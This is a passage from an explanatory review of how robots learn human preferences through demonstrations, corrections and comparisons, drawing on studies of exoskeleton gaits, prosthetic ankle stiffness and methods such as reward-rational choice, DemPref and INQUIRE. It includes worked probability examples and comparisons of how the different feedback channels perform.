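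With six settings and ten values for each, there are a million possible gaits. Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, made the search manageable by looking along one random line at a time through the best gait so far. Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020), in *ROIAL*, wanted a map of everything a wearer liked and disliked, so they also asked for a rating of each gait from "very bad" to "good". Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, tuned a lighter device that helps people who can already walk by adding force at their hips. All four groups then checked their models against new answers:

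| Study | Wearers | Settings tuned | Learning phase, per wearer | Check against new answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tucker and colleagues, 2019 | 3 | 1 | 20 walks | All 3 rankings matched |
| Tucker and colleagues, 2020 | 6 | 6 | 30 walks | 20 of 24 choices matched |
| Li and colleagues | 3 | 4 | 30 walks | Most ratings within one category |
| Liu and colleagues | 5 | 6 | 20 comparisons at each speed | 90.7% of choices matched |

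These results are good for so few answers, but the checks were fairly easy. In the 2019 study, wearers ranked the gaits that the model rated best, average and worst. In the 2020 and 2026 studies, wearers compared the predicted favourite with random settings, and one wearer in the 2020 study preferred the random gait three times out of four. Liu and colleagues found that wearers chose the predicted favourite less reliably when the alternative was similar. The "within one category" standard is also lenient, because a prediction of "neutral" passes if the wearer says "bad", "neutral" or "good". *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (2025) describes a stricter check, in which wearers made 12 comparisons and then compared their chosen setting with an altered version of it.

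Wearers' preferences also differed too much for one formula to replace asking them. In the 2020 study, a formula that favoured static balance matched every choice one wearer made, while one that favoured the opposite matched every choice made by two others.

All the wearers in the table were able-bodied. People with paraplegia may have little feeling in their legs and so less to judge by, and both 2020 papers call for studies with them. The setting that feels most comfortable may also not be the one that helps most. Liu and colleagues' wearers used about 15% less energy than when walking without the device. But the researchers didn't measure energy use at settings the wearers had rejected, so the saving may come from having the device's assistance at all rather than from the choice of setting.

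### Users and prosthetists choose differently

Both the user of an artificial foot and the *prosthetist*, the specialist who fits artificial limbs, can give an opinion on it. The foot works like a spring. If it is too soft, it slaps the ground and gives too little support at the end of the step. If it is too stiff, each step jolts the leg and the knee may bend backwards.

Researchers have studied people's preferences using an artificial ankle whose small motor changes its stiffness between steps. They measured the kind of answers a learning robot would depend on, though they weren't training one.

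Prosthesis users can feel small differences in ankle stiffness. Shepherd, Azocar and colleagues (2018), in *Amputee perception of prosthetic ankle stiffness during locomotion*, tested eight people with a below-knee amputation. On average, when the stiffness changed by 7.7%, they could tell with 75% accuracy whether the ankle had become stiffer or softer. Neighbouring grades of one popular commercial foot differ in stiffness by roughly 11 to 14%. When the same people used a dial to find their favourite setting five times, their choices had a standard deviation of 14.2% of the average. The people who were better at sensing changes also chose more consistently.

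Shepherd and Rouse (2020), in *Comparing preference of ankle–foot stiffness in below-knee amputees and prosthetists*, then asked seven users and seven prosthetists the same question. Each user walked ten metres and back with the ankle at a random stiffness, while several prosthetists watched from the side. After each walk, everyone privately marked whether they would make the ankle stiffer or softer. Each user did this 39 times, then 14 to 23 more times near their favourite setting without the prosthetists.

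On average, the prosthetists preferred a setting 26% stiffer than the user did, though the gap was 40 to 50% for some users and small for others. The users were also much more consistent, with a spread of 5.6% compared with 23% for the prosthetists. A typical user would therefore ask for a softer ankle 84% of the time when it was 5.6% stiffer than they liked, while a typical prosthetist was that reliable only when it was 23% stiffer than the prosthetist preferred.

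The users' consistency does not show that they were better judges, because a person can be consistently wrong, like the carer who always lifts her father the same way. The users also had more practice with the ankle, and some may have hidden its effects by moving their knees differently. The prosthetists had only about 15 seconds to watch each walk. They may have chosen stiffer settings because the problems of a soft foot are easier to see, or because they consider them more harmful. Shepherd and Rouse warn that there was no correct answer to compare either group with.

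Each user then worked with one prosthetist to agree on a setting. The agreed settings didn't consistently favour the user or the prosthetist, and in five of the six pairs with complete data they fell within the range of the two people's preferences. One very consistent user moved a long way towards the prosthetist's choice, and later said the prosthetist possibly knew what would be best in the long term. In another pair, the prosthetist let the user suggest most of the changes because the changes were too small to see. With so few pairs, it is hard to find any pattern beyond who was willing to defer to whom.

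### Whether people prefer what is good for them

Clites, Shepherd and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding patient preference in prosthetic ankle stiffness*, looked for measurable benefits of the preferred setting. Seven users chose a stiffness with a dial, then walked at that setting and at settings 15% and 30% above and below it. Their energy use didn't change across the settings. Of 25 measures of how they moved, only the match between the movements of the artificial ankle and the other ankle was best near the preferred setting.

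The match was best when the ankle was about 7% softer than the user preferred, with an uncertainty range of 18% softer to 4% stiffer. This may matter for health because researchers have linked uneven walking to knee arthritis. The result held up after correcting statistically for testing 25 measures, but Clites and colleagues call this part of the work exploratory.

In a timed walk, however, people walked more slowly when the ankle was softer than they preferred, but not when it was stiffer. If the same holds for the people in Shepherd and Rouse's study, the prosthetists' settings would make the ankles less symmetrical without slowing anyone down. Neither measure shows which setting would be better for the knee after ten years, because Clites and colleagues didn't follow anyone's health over time.

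Prosthetists usually choose a foot's stiffness grade from a manufacturer's chart based on weight and activity level, but these charts are also a poor guide to what people will like. In the study by Clites and colleagues, body weight explained only about 5% of the variation in the stiffness users preferred, and the relationship was not statistically significant. The charts may still protect people from harm.

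A robot that needs 20 answers can't wait years for each one, so it can't rely on users to judge the long-term outcome instead. *The Footropter* (Bartlett, Moores and colleagues, 2025) reports that patients typically try only one prosthetic foot and then wear it for years. By the time a knee hurts, the user may also be older, heavier or less active, so the pain is weak evidence about the foot.

Even a one-minute gap between settings may make them harder to compare. Bartlett and colleagues built a foot that a prosthetist can adjust with hand tools, so that patients can compare settings as they would lenses at an eye test. Changing the front and back of the foot took just over a minute, and the user had to sit down. The two people who tried it needed 24 and 22 comparisons and were less consistent than users in the earlier studies. They also seemed to forget the previous setting at times. Both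 ended up at the softest setting available for one part of the foot, so they may have preferred an even softer one.

### Corrections need the same judgement

Someone correcting a robot has to judge its behaviour without a better version to compare it with. The users in Shepherd and Rouse's study could do this. They felt one setting at a time and said whether they wanted it stiffer or softer, which is closer to a correction than to a choice between two behaviours. They had first practised for about half an hour, and the experimenter had told them which changes were stiffer and which were softer.

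The prosthetists would probably have let more settings pass. In their written comments, they approved of a wide range of settings, with a standard deviation of 18%. A robot that treated such a supervisor's silence as approval would learn that all these settings were about equally good, although a user could easily feel the difference between some of them.

Two people can also correct the same robot in opposite directions. If the user prefers an ankle stiffness of 100 units and the prosthetist prefers 126, then at 110 the user will ask for a softer ankle and the prosthetist for a stiffer one. A robot programmed to treat both corrections as coming from one person with one goal will treat the disagreement as noise and settle in between. More corrections would increase its confidence in this compromise, even if the user is right about comfort and the prosthetist is right about the knee.

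### Dividing the questions

One remedy is to ask specialists what is safe and users what is comfortable. Exoskeleton researchers have done something like this. In Tucker's and Li's studies, wearers chose among gaits that a computer had calculated in advance to be stable, and Liu and colleagues fixed a safe range for the settings before anyone made a choice. Li and colleagues also let wearers report gaits that felt unsafe, and the system then avoided similar ones. Such reports can identify a gait that frightens the wearer, but not one that does harm the wearer can't feel. These studies show that the arrangement is practical, but they didn't compare it with any other.

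The division is harder when one setting affects both comfort and safety, as an ankle's stiffness does. The specialist could then set an acceptable range and let the user choose within it. Shepherd and Rouse's averages give a rough example. If the user prefers a stiffness of 100, and the prosthetist prefers 126 but accepts anything within 18% of that (about 103 to 149), the user could choose 103, and most users wouldn't feel the difference. But if the prosthetist prefers 145, the range starts at about 119, and the user would notice the difference. This approach could settle typical disagreements but not the largest ones, and it assumes that a walk that looks fine to a prosthetist is also safe in the long run.

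Users can also report what they feel and let the specialist decide what to change. Shepherd and Rouse point out that a patient is unlikely to ask for a less stiff ankle, but may complain of feeling as if they are "walking uphill". Bartlett and colleagues tried this with one user and 27 combinations of stiffness and foot angle. In seven of the nine cases where he felt he was falling forward, the foot was tilted toes up. This suggests that a user's sensations can help identify the right adjustment, but one person's reports are very limited evidence.

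Another remedy is to show measured outcomes beside each option, so that the user doesn't have to sense them. Wilde and colleagues' study of traffic rules did this with journey times, but it had no comparison group without them, so it doesn't show how much they contributed. For a prosthetic ankle, a screen could show how closely the two ankles match, since Clites and colleagues say an untrained eye can hardly see the changes. But a display is useful only if it shows something that predicts harm. Shepherd and Rouse report that the search for such a measure of foot stiffness has produced tentative and often contradictory guidelines.

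Explaining the question has better experimental support, since it helped Merker and colleagues' robot learn. But their explanations were about distances, which people could see and already understood. Explaining hidden harm would mean teaching the user something new, such as why a comfortable foot might be bad for the knee. Bartlett and colleagues suggest that patients may need this kind of education to benefit from their own preferences, but they didn't test this.

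The robot could also give more weight to people who seem more competent, but it would need a way to measure competence. A standard statistical method is to weight each answer by one over the square of its spread. With spreads of 5.6% and 23%, the user's answer would count about 17 times as much as the prosthetist's, and the robot would choose a stiffness only about 1.5% above the user's favourite. That is sensible if the question is about comfort. If it is about long-term health, the robot would largely ignore the specialist because the user's answers are more consistent. As with Carreno-Medrano and colleagues' method, the robot would mistake consistent errors for skill.

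Weights make more sense if they depend on the question and on what the person can perceive. Bartlett and colleagues suggest relying less on formal preferences when a patient has limited mobility, and more on the patient's reported sensations and what the prosthetist sees. The 2018 ankle study gives this weak support. People who reported better mobility tended to detect smaller differences in stiffness, but the link was statistically significant only after the researchers excluded one participant who had misunderstood the instructions. A robot could test a user's perception directly by changing a setting slightly and asking whether the user feels a difference. That would show whether the user can judge comfort, but a specialist would still have to decide which questions are about comfort alone.

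## The three channels compared and combined

A home robot may get all three kinds of input in the same week. The therapist guides its arm through a lift, the daughter pushes the arm away from her father's neck, and he says which of two lifts he prefers. If the robot learned from each input with a separate method, it would have several estimates of what people want and would still have to merge them.

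Jeon and colleagues avoid this by applying the noisy-choice model to every input, an approach they call *reward-rational choice*. The robot's designer has to specify the options the person was choosing from and the trajectory that each option stands for.

| Input | Options | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | That trajectory |
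| Correction, treated as a push | Every push the person could have given at that moment | The robot's path, bent by the push |
| Correction, treated as an improved path | The robot's path and the person's version of it | That path |
| Preference | The trajectories the robot showed | That trajectory |

A stop button helps show why the options need translating into trajectories. Pressing the button has no reward by itself, because the reward function only scores what the robot does. But a press leads to a trajectory in which the robot follows its path up to that moment and then stays still, while leaving the button alone leads to the full path. If the user presses the button, the robot can infer that she would rather it stopped halfway across the table than finished.

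Jeon and colleagues express nine kinds of input from earlier research in this form, including spoken instructions and the state in which people left a room. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) does the same for six kinds, including numerical ratings.

### Three paths across a table

A small example shows how the channels differ. The robot can carry the coffee along three paths, and it considers three goals the user might have, all equally likely at first. These are the rewards:

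| Goal | A: over the laptop | B: around it, high | C: around it, low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Avoid the laptop and stay low | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Take the shortest path | 2 | 0 | 0 |

With β at 1, a user who wants to avoid the laptop and stay low demonstrates C with this probability:

exp(3) / (exp(0) + exp(1) + exp(3)) = 20.1 / 23.8 = 84%

The probability is 47% if she only wants to avoid the laptop and 11% if she wants the shortest path. Dividing each by their sum gives the robot's new beliefs, shown in the first row of the next table.

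When the robot asks for her preference, it shows her only A and B, so only those two appear in the sum. When she corrects the robot, she moves it from B to C, and the robot treats this as choosing C over B.

| What the user does | Avoid the laptop | Avoid it and stay low | Shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates C | 33% | 59% | 8% |
| Prefers B to A | 51% | 42% | 7% |
| Corrects B to C | 27% | 47% | 27% |
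| All three | 27% | 72% | 1% |

From the demonstration, the robot can infer with fair confidence that the laptop matters, but it can't rule out that she took the low path by chance. Someone who only wants to avoid the laptop would take the low path about as often as the high one.

The preference can't show whether she would rather have the low path, because the robot didn't offer it. The robot considers "avoid the laptop" slightly more likely only because someone who wants the cup low would value B a little less.

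The correction reveals nothing about the laptop. Both paths go around it, so "avoid the laptop" and "shortest path" stay equally likely.

To combine the inputs, the robot multiplies the three probabilities for each goal and rescales the results. The preference and the demonstration nearly eliminate the shortest path, and the correction adds the evidence about height that the preference lacks.

These inputs differ largely because the robot assumes the user had different options when giving each one. If it assumed that the user could also have pushed the arm onto path A, the correction would have the same three options as the demonstration and lead to the same beliefs.

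This also makes it risky for the robot to guess which options the user had. Suppose a chair keeps her from guiding the arm along the low path, C, so she can only show A or B, and she shows B. A robot that accounts for the chair would reach the same beliefs as after the preference, with a 42% probability that she wants the cup low. A robot that assumes she could have shown C puts that probability at 17%. If she shows B five times, the second robot rates "avoid the laptop" as more than 1,000 times as likely as "avoid it and stay low", although she could never have shown the low path.

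### When some inputs are less reliable

People make more mistakes when guiding an arm than when answering a question, so Jeon and colleagues give each input its own β:

P(all inputs | reward) = product over inputs of P(choice | reward, options, β of that input)

Suppose the user's hand slips and her demonstration goes over the laptop. If the robot uses a β of 1 for the demonstration, it calculates an 88% chance that she wants the shortest path. If it uses 0.2, to allow for clumsy demonstrations, the chance is 46%. She then says that she prefers B to A, and the robot uses a β of 1 for her answer. The chance that she wants the shortest path falls to 52% if the robot used a β of 1 for the demonstration, and to 11% if it used 0.2.

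Ghosal and colleagues found that robots learn better rewards when researchers fit β to real data for each kind of input, even when people make systematic errors that the model doesn't include. They also found that comparisons become more informative than demonstrations when people act very unreliably, even if β is the same for both. This is probably because an unreliable demonstrator picks almost at random from a huge number of trajectories, while a comparison can present two that clearly differ.

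Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, used a default β of 0.02 for demonstrations, while their basic model of preferences is equivalent to a β of 1. A reward difference of 50 between two demonstrations therefore counts as much as a difference of 1 between two options in a preference question.

Separate β values don't help when the same mistake affects every channel. The formula multiplies the probabilities, which assumes that, for a given goal, an error in one input makes an error in the next no more likely. But the daughter, who wrongly believes that method A is safer for her father, would demonstrate A, correct the robot towards A and choose A over B. The robot would treat these inputs as three separate pieces of evidence, although they all come from one false belief. With the rewards from the earlier lifting example and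 a β of 1, it would calculate that they are about 400 times as likely if she wants speed as if she wants safety.

Mehta and Losey suggest that a robot could use one channel to detect bias in another. Someone who can't reach across a table will give demonstrations that all stop short, but can still recognise that a path reaching the far side is better. If the demonstrations and preferences disagree in this way, the robot could learn to trust the preferences. They haven't built this, and it would work only if the cause of the bias leaves at least one channel unaffected.

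### Learning from all three with one network

Mehta and Losey built a robot that learns from demonstrations, corrections and preferences. The robot turns every input into pairs of paths in which one should score higher than the other, then uses these pairs to train the neural network that scores its states.

The robot makes altered copies of a demonstration by bending its path smoothly in random ways, and assumes that the original is better than each copy. When a person corrects part of the robot's path, the robot assumes that the corrected section is better than both its own version and bent copies of the correction. When a person gives a preference, they choose the better path directly. The robot doesn't compare the chosen path with bent copies, because that path may only be the less bad of two poor options.

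Every pair then adds the same kind of term to the training loss:

loss = −log [exp(score of better path) / (exp(score of better path) + exp(score of worse path))]

The loss for a pair is 0.13 if the network scores the better path 2 points higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scores the better path 2 points lower. Training adjusts the network to minimize the total loss over all three channels. The number of pairs from each channel determines its weight, and Mehta and Losey weighted all three equally.

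The bent copies of a demonstration stand in for the options the robot can't see. They stay fairly close to the original, so if the demonstration passes the laptop on the left, the robot can't directly compare it with a route on the right and has to rely on the network to generalise.

The robot trains three networks to score paths and averages their scores. When it asks for a preference, it looks for two paths that the networks rank differently, with each network confident in its own ranking. After each input, it retrains the networks and plans the path with the highest score. It doesn't have to practise by trial and error, which could be dangerous while a person's hands are on the arm.

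### What happened with six inputs

Mehta and Losey compared eleven methods on two tasks in which 15 simulated people taught a robot arm to carry coffee. In one task the arm had to stay close to the table, and in the other it had to avoid a laptop. Seven were versions of their own method, one for every combination of the three channels. Another three learned without a list of features: behaviour cloning, an inverse reinforcement learning method called AIRL, and a method developed for Atari games that learns from demonstrations and preferences. The last, Jeon and colleagues' approach, had a complete list of features.

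Mehta and Losey gave each method six inputs. When a version of their own method used several channels, they split the inputs evenly among them, so the full version learned from two demonstrations, two corrections and two preferences. It had significantly lower regret than the other six versions and the three methods without features, and did about as well as the method that was given every feature.

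Corrections alone led to lower regret than demonstrations alone. But the robot received all the demonstrations before it learned from any of them, whereas it updated its plan after each correction, so the simulated person could use the next correction to fix what was still wrong. Mehta and Losey attribute the result to this step-by-step feedback. The result therefore isn't good evidence that a correction inherently teaches more than a demonstration. In a fairer comparison, the robot would also attempt the task after each demonstration.

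Adding a channel didn't always help. Three corrections and three preferences led to higher regret than six corrections, which makes sense because the number of inputs was fixed and each preference replaced a correction. The simulated people knew their own reward function and tried to optimise it in every channel, so none of them had trouble steering a robot arm or misunderstood what was good for them.

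### The study with real people

For the study with real people, Mehta and Losey recruited 15 participants from their campus, with an average age of 25. Five taught the arm to carry a cup close to the table, five taught it to keep away from them, and five taught it to scoop with a cup and then pour. Everyone taught their task from scratch with four methods, in varying order:

| Method | Six inputs from each person |
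|---|---|
| Mehta and Losey's | 2 demonstrations, 2 corrections, 2 preferences |
| Behaviour cloning | 6 demonstrations |
| AIRL | 6 demonstrations |
| Atari method | 2 demonstrations, 4 preferences |

Their method had the lowest average regret on all three tasks. On the task of keeping away from the person, it was significantly better than all three alternatives. On the other two tasks, it was significantly better than AIRL and the Atari method but not than behaviour cloning.

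Participants also rated it as the best learner. They would rather use it again than AIRL or the Atari method, but they didn't significantly prefer it to behaviour cloning. Speed may have influenced these answers, because teaching took about 10 minutes with either this method or behaviour cloning, and more than 15 with the other two.

The study doesn't show how much the mixture of channels helped, because behaviour cloning and the new method differed in both the inputs people gave and the algorithm that learned from them. To isolate the effect of the channels, real people would also have had to teach the new algorithm with six demonstrations, but only simulated people did that.

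Participants' choices also show a limit of corrections. When the robot learned by behaviour cloning or AIRL, participants could correct part of its movement after the first two demonstrations, but it was still so far from succeeding that they kept demonstrating the whole task.

People also didn't clearly enjoy having more ways to teach. Their ratings of how easy it was to give feedback and how much they liked using different kinds didn't differ significantly between the methods.

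### When the robot's list of features is incomplete

Mehta and Losey also tested what happens when the robot lacks a feature for something the person cares about. In one test, ten simulated people each gave a real robot arm one demonstration and 19 corrections. Mehta and Losey compared their network with coactive learning, which assumes its list of features is complete, and with FERL, which can learn a missing feature from extra demonstrations of that feature. FERL received ten of these extra demonstrations for each missing feature, in addition to the 20 inputs.

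| What the robot knew | How the network compared |
|---|---|
| Every feature | Equal to both on the table task, worse than FERL on the laptop task, worse than both at keeping a cup upright |
| Only the distance to the goal | Better than both on the laptop and cup tasks; on the table task, better than FERL but not significantly different from coactive learning |
| No features | Better than both on all three tasks |

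A good list of features is therefore useful, because the robot doesn't have to work out from a few inputs what might matter.

Extra answers can make a robot perform worse if its list of features is incomplete. In another test, 500 simulated people each gave one demonstration and then answered ten questions. A robot given all three relevant features did better than the network. A robot given only two got worse with more answers, because it attributed each choice to one of those two features. The network, which had no list of features, ended up with lower regret than the two-feature robot. The network learned more from questions it chose than from random ones, but with either kind it did better than after the demonstration alone.

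### Demonstrations first, then preferences

In that last test, the robot with the list of features used a method called DemPref. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) developed it in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* to combine the richer information in demonstrations with the greater accuracy of preferences.

DemPref uses the demonstrations to form a rough belief about the weights w, and then refines it with preferences:

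initial belief in w ∝ exp(β × w · total features of the demonstrations)

This favours weights that give the demonstrations a high reward. The robot can calculate it almost immediately because the formula leaves out Z(w), the sum over all possible trajectories that makes inverse reinforcement learning slow.

In simulation, a single demonstration replaced many questions. The table shows how many questions the robot needed to reach the same accuracy:

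| Task | With one demonstration | Without a demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Driving on a highway | 10 | 30 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 10 | 35 |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 10 | 20 |

Adding more demonstrations helped less reliably. Three worked better than one for landing the spacecraft and, early on, for driving. For the robot arm, three worked worse than one, though still better than none. Good demonstrations were harder to produce for the arm, and Palan and colleagues explain that several poor ones made the robot more confident in the wrong weights, so it needed more answers to correct them.

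They also tried keeping the demonstration as an option during the questions. The person ranks it against two new trajectories, and the winner replaces it in the next round. This guarantees each question at least one reasonable path, and it helped most when the original demonstration was poor.

Fifteen people then taught a real arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. They gave five demonstrations to a robot that used inverse reinforcement learning, and one demonstration plus 15 answers to a robot that used DemPref. They thought the DemPref robot did the task significantly better and would rather use that system again.

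This study is better evidence about the channels than Mehta and Losey's, because Palan and colleagues chose the numbers of inputs so that a simulated user would teach both robots about equally well. The gap therefore probably comes from something the simulated user didn't have to deal with, most obviously steering the arm from a keyboard. One participant found it difficult "as someone who [is not] kinetically gifted". The robot that had learned only from demonstrations often didn't reach for the goal. Sometimes it had learned to put so much weight on avoiding the block that it stayed away from the goal when the block was nearer than in training.

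Still, people didn't find DemPref significantly easier to use. The computer took about 45 seconds to produce each question, so 15 questions meant about 11 minutes of waiting. One person found it hard to tell what the questions were about. Palan and colleagues had chosen the questions by volume removal, which tends to offer two nearly identical options.

### Why the order matters

Bıyık and colleagues later proved that a robot learns at least as much when it gets demonstrations before asking its questions as when it gets them afterward. A demonstration contains the same information whenever the person gives it, but seeing it first lets the robot avoid questions that the demonstration has already answered.

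The argument is straightforward for one question. For a series, it also assumes that the robot's later choices turn out well, and picking the best question at each step doesn't necessarily produce the best series.

In simulation, Bıyık and colleagues gave a robot one demonstration and 15 answers to preference questions on four tasks, with 100 different reward functions for each. Starting with the demonstration was consistently but only slightly better than giving it later. Leaving it out was much worse, especially after only a few questions. The demonstration was the best path in a large collection, which is better than most people could provide. For someone who can give a decent demonstration, giving one seems to matter much more than when they give it.

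The father in bed can't guide the arm through a lift. A robot could still start with a demonstration from the therapist and then ask the father questions, but the formula assumes that all the inputs come from one reward function, so his answers would refine an initial belief about what the therapist wants. Each person in these studies taught their own robot, so the results don't show how well it would work to split the teaching between two people.

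### What each channel could convey in the long run

Demonstrations are a good start, but comparisons can eventually teach a robot more. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) points out that a demonstration only shows that one path is better than others from the same starting position. A correction has the same limit, because the person changes a path that the robot has already begun. A comparison can involve any two trajectories, such as a short one that passes over the laptop and a long one that starts at the other end of the table and spills a little coffee.

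The paper proves that comparisons can therefore rule out more reward functions than either demonstrations or corrections can. This result is about all possible comparisons taken together, and a single answer still provides at most one bit. It also assumes that people can compare paths that start in different places, which may be difficult because the paths differ in so many ways at once.

Jeon and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulation where a program moved across a grid of coloured squares and had to learn which colours the user liked. At each step, it could request the demonstration or comparison expected to rule out the most reward functions. Demonstrations were the best choice early on, and comparisons were the best choice later. Combining the two led to lower regret than demonstrations alone and took fewer inputs than comparisons alone. The simulated users never made mistakes,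 so the experiment did not measure how hard either kind of input is to give.

### Letting the robot choose how to ask

With DemPref, the designer decides in advance when to switch from demonstrations to questions. *INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2023) lets the robot choose each time whether to ask for a demonstration, a correction, a preference or a verdict of good or bad.

The robot first samples possible weights and possible trajectories from its current position. For each kind of input, it finds the request with the highest expected information gain. It then makes the best of these four requests, updates its weights and starts again.

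On three of the four simulated problems, the robot asked for a demonstration first and then mostly for preferences, much as DemPref would. On the fourth, which didn't allow demonstrations, it asked for 14 to 18 corrections before switching to preferences. So corrections, like demonstrations, can provide a rough outline for preferences to refine.

Choosing the kind of input each time helped most when the robot had to ask every question from the same starting position. Further demonstrations from there are likely to look much like the first, so a method that always asks for three learns little from the last two. Averaged over all the problems, Fitzgerald and colleagues' robot learned better than DemPref and robots that used only one kind of input.

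The robot can also take the person's effort into account. Fitzgerald and colleagues assigned an effort score of 20 to a demonstration, 15 to a correction, 10 to a preference and 5 to a verdict, and divided each request's information by the logarithm of its score. With these scores, the robot asked for more verdicts.

The logarithm keeps the penalty for effort quite mild. A demonstration is rated at four times the effort of a verdict, but the robot will choose it if it offers 1.9 times the information. The designer would probably need a stronger penalty for someone who gets tired after two demonstrations. The effort ratings were only examples, and the right ones would depend on the user. The father might find it easy to answer ten questions and impossible to give one demonstration.

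Fitzgerald and colleagues tested this only with a simulated teacher who always gave the best available response, and used the same β for every kind of input. They point out that mistakes have different consequences in different channels. A flawed demonstration may still complete the task, but someone who gives the wrong verdict tells the robot the opposite of what they mean. They propose a separate β for each kind of input as future work. Separate values could change the robot's choices considerably, because a demonstration from a clumsy user contains much less information than the robot in these tests expected.

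The best kind of request also depends on how the robot represents the goal. *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning* (Callaghan, 2023) compared a reward function that only weights each feature by importance with one that also includes a preferred value, such as a particular height above the table. In simulation, the choice of reward function changed how often the robot asked for each kind of input. The robot usually learned best when its reward function had the same structure as the teacher's.

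### When the person chooses the channel

A robot at home can't always decide how people respond to it. If the daughter can push the arm, press a stop button or wait and complain afterwards, her choice among these may be evidence of what she wants. Jeon and colleagues call this choice *meta-choice* and model it with the noisy-choice formula too, treating the person as first picking a channel and then an input within it.

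In one simulation, a robot crosses a grid with patches of lava, and the user can correct its path or switch it off. In one layout, every possible correction still leads through the lava, so switching the robot off is the best choice. A robot that takes this into account becomes more confident that lava is bad when the user switches it off. In another layout, the user corrects the robot although she could have switched it off, which suggests that she wants it to reach the goal. In both layouts, a robot that considered what else the user could have done learned more than one that didn't.

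Reading meaning into a person's choice of channel can backfire if they chose it for other reasons. When the simulated user picked between the two channels at random, a robot that read meaning into the choice did badly. Jeon and colleagues therefore recommend not treating the choice as informative for people who are poor at choosing the best channel.

People at home may also choose a channel because it is the only one they can use. The father would press the stop button because he can't reach the arm. A robot that treated correction as an option he had would infer that no correction was good enough, when he might only have wanted to give the arm a small push.

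### The channels side by side

The table summarises the main differences. It lists pushes and takeovers separately because they require different things from the teacher.

| Channel | What it conveys | What the teacher must know | What the teacher must be able to do | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | One complete way to do the task | How to do the task well, and what a robot needs to see | Steer the robot from start to finish | Often under a minute each, but a policy may need dozens or hundreds | The robot copies a poor method, or gets into a situation that nobody showed it |
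| Correction by push | How one part of a movement should change | What a better movement would look like | Notice the problem in time, reach the arm and push it the right way | A few seconds of effort, plus the time spent watching | The robot changes something the person didn't mean to change |
| Correction by takeover | What to do from a position where the robot went wrong | How to recover and continue the task | Notice the problem in time and control the robot from an awkward position | Close supervision, sometimes with the person in control for much of the task | The robot copies hesitation, or a poor method performed confidently |
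| Preference | Which of the behaviours shown is better | What makes one behaviour better, including effects that appear later | Watch or feel each option and remember it long enough to compare | Little physical effort, but at least two behaviours to watch for at most one bit per pair | The person can't perceive the difference that matters, or the robot never offers the behaviour they want |
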